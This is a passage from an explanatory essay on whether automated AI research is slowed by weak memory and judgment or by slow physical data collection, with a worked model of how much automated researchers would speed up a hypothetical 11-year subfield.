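Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research requires the abilities that lag. It doesn't require physical skill, but it does require memory, because a researcher who can't remember last month's failed experiments will repeat them. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is too messy for AI to automate much earlier than other remote work. If he is right, weak memory or judgment could delay automated research and the help it is expected to give other subfields. METR's November update offers some support for his view. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work that called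 for judgment, even though the best could complete week-long tasks whose answers a program can check.

The other dispute is whether automated researchers could improve a subfield that depends on slow physical data. Erdil expects shortages of real-world data and of computing power for experiments to limit these researchers. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much more computing power. The acceleration at Anthropic is far less than tenfold, so it doesn't refute him.

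How much automated research would speed up the imaginary 11-year subfield depends on how much of the work is collecting physical data. Suppose automated researchers arrive after 27 months and do their part of the work ten times as fast as people. If they can do all the work, the subfield reaches month-long tasks about three years after the start instead of 11. If half the work is data collection that continues at the old speed, it takes about seven years. If nine tenths is data collection, it takes about ten.

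Collecting physical data doesn't have to stay slow, however. A company with ten times as many robots can collect data roughly ten times as fast, if it can pay for them. Simulation can also replace some of the data, as it did in depth estimation. But somebody still has to build the robots, and simulated objects don't always behave like real ones. A slow subfield is therefore most likely to delay general AI if the definition of general AI includes physical work and neither more robots nor simulation can provide the data.
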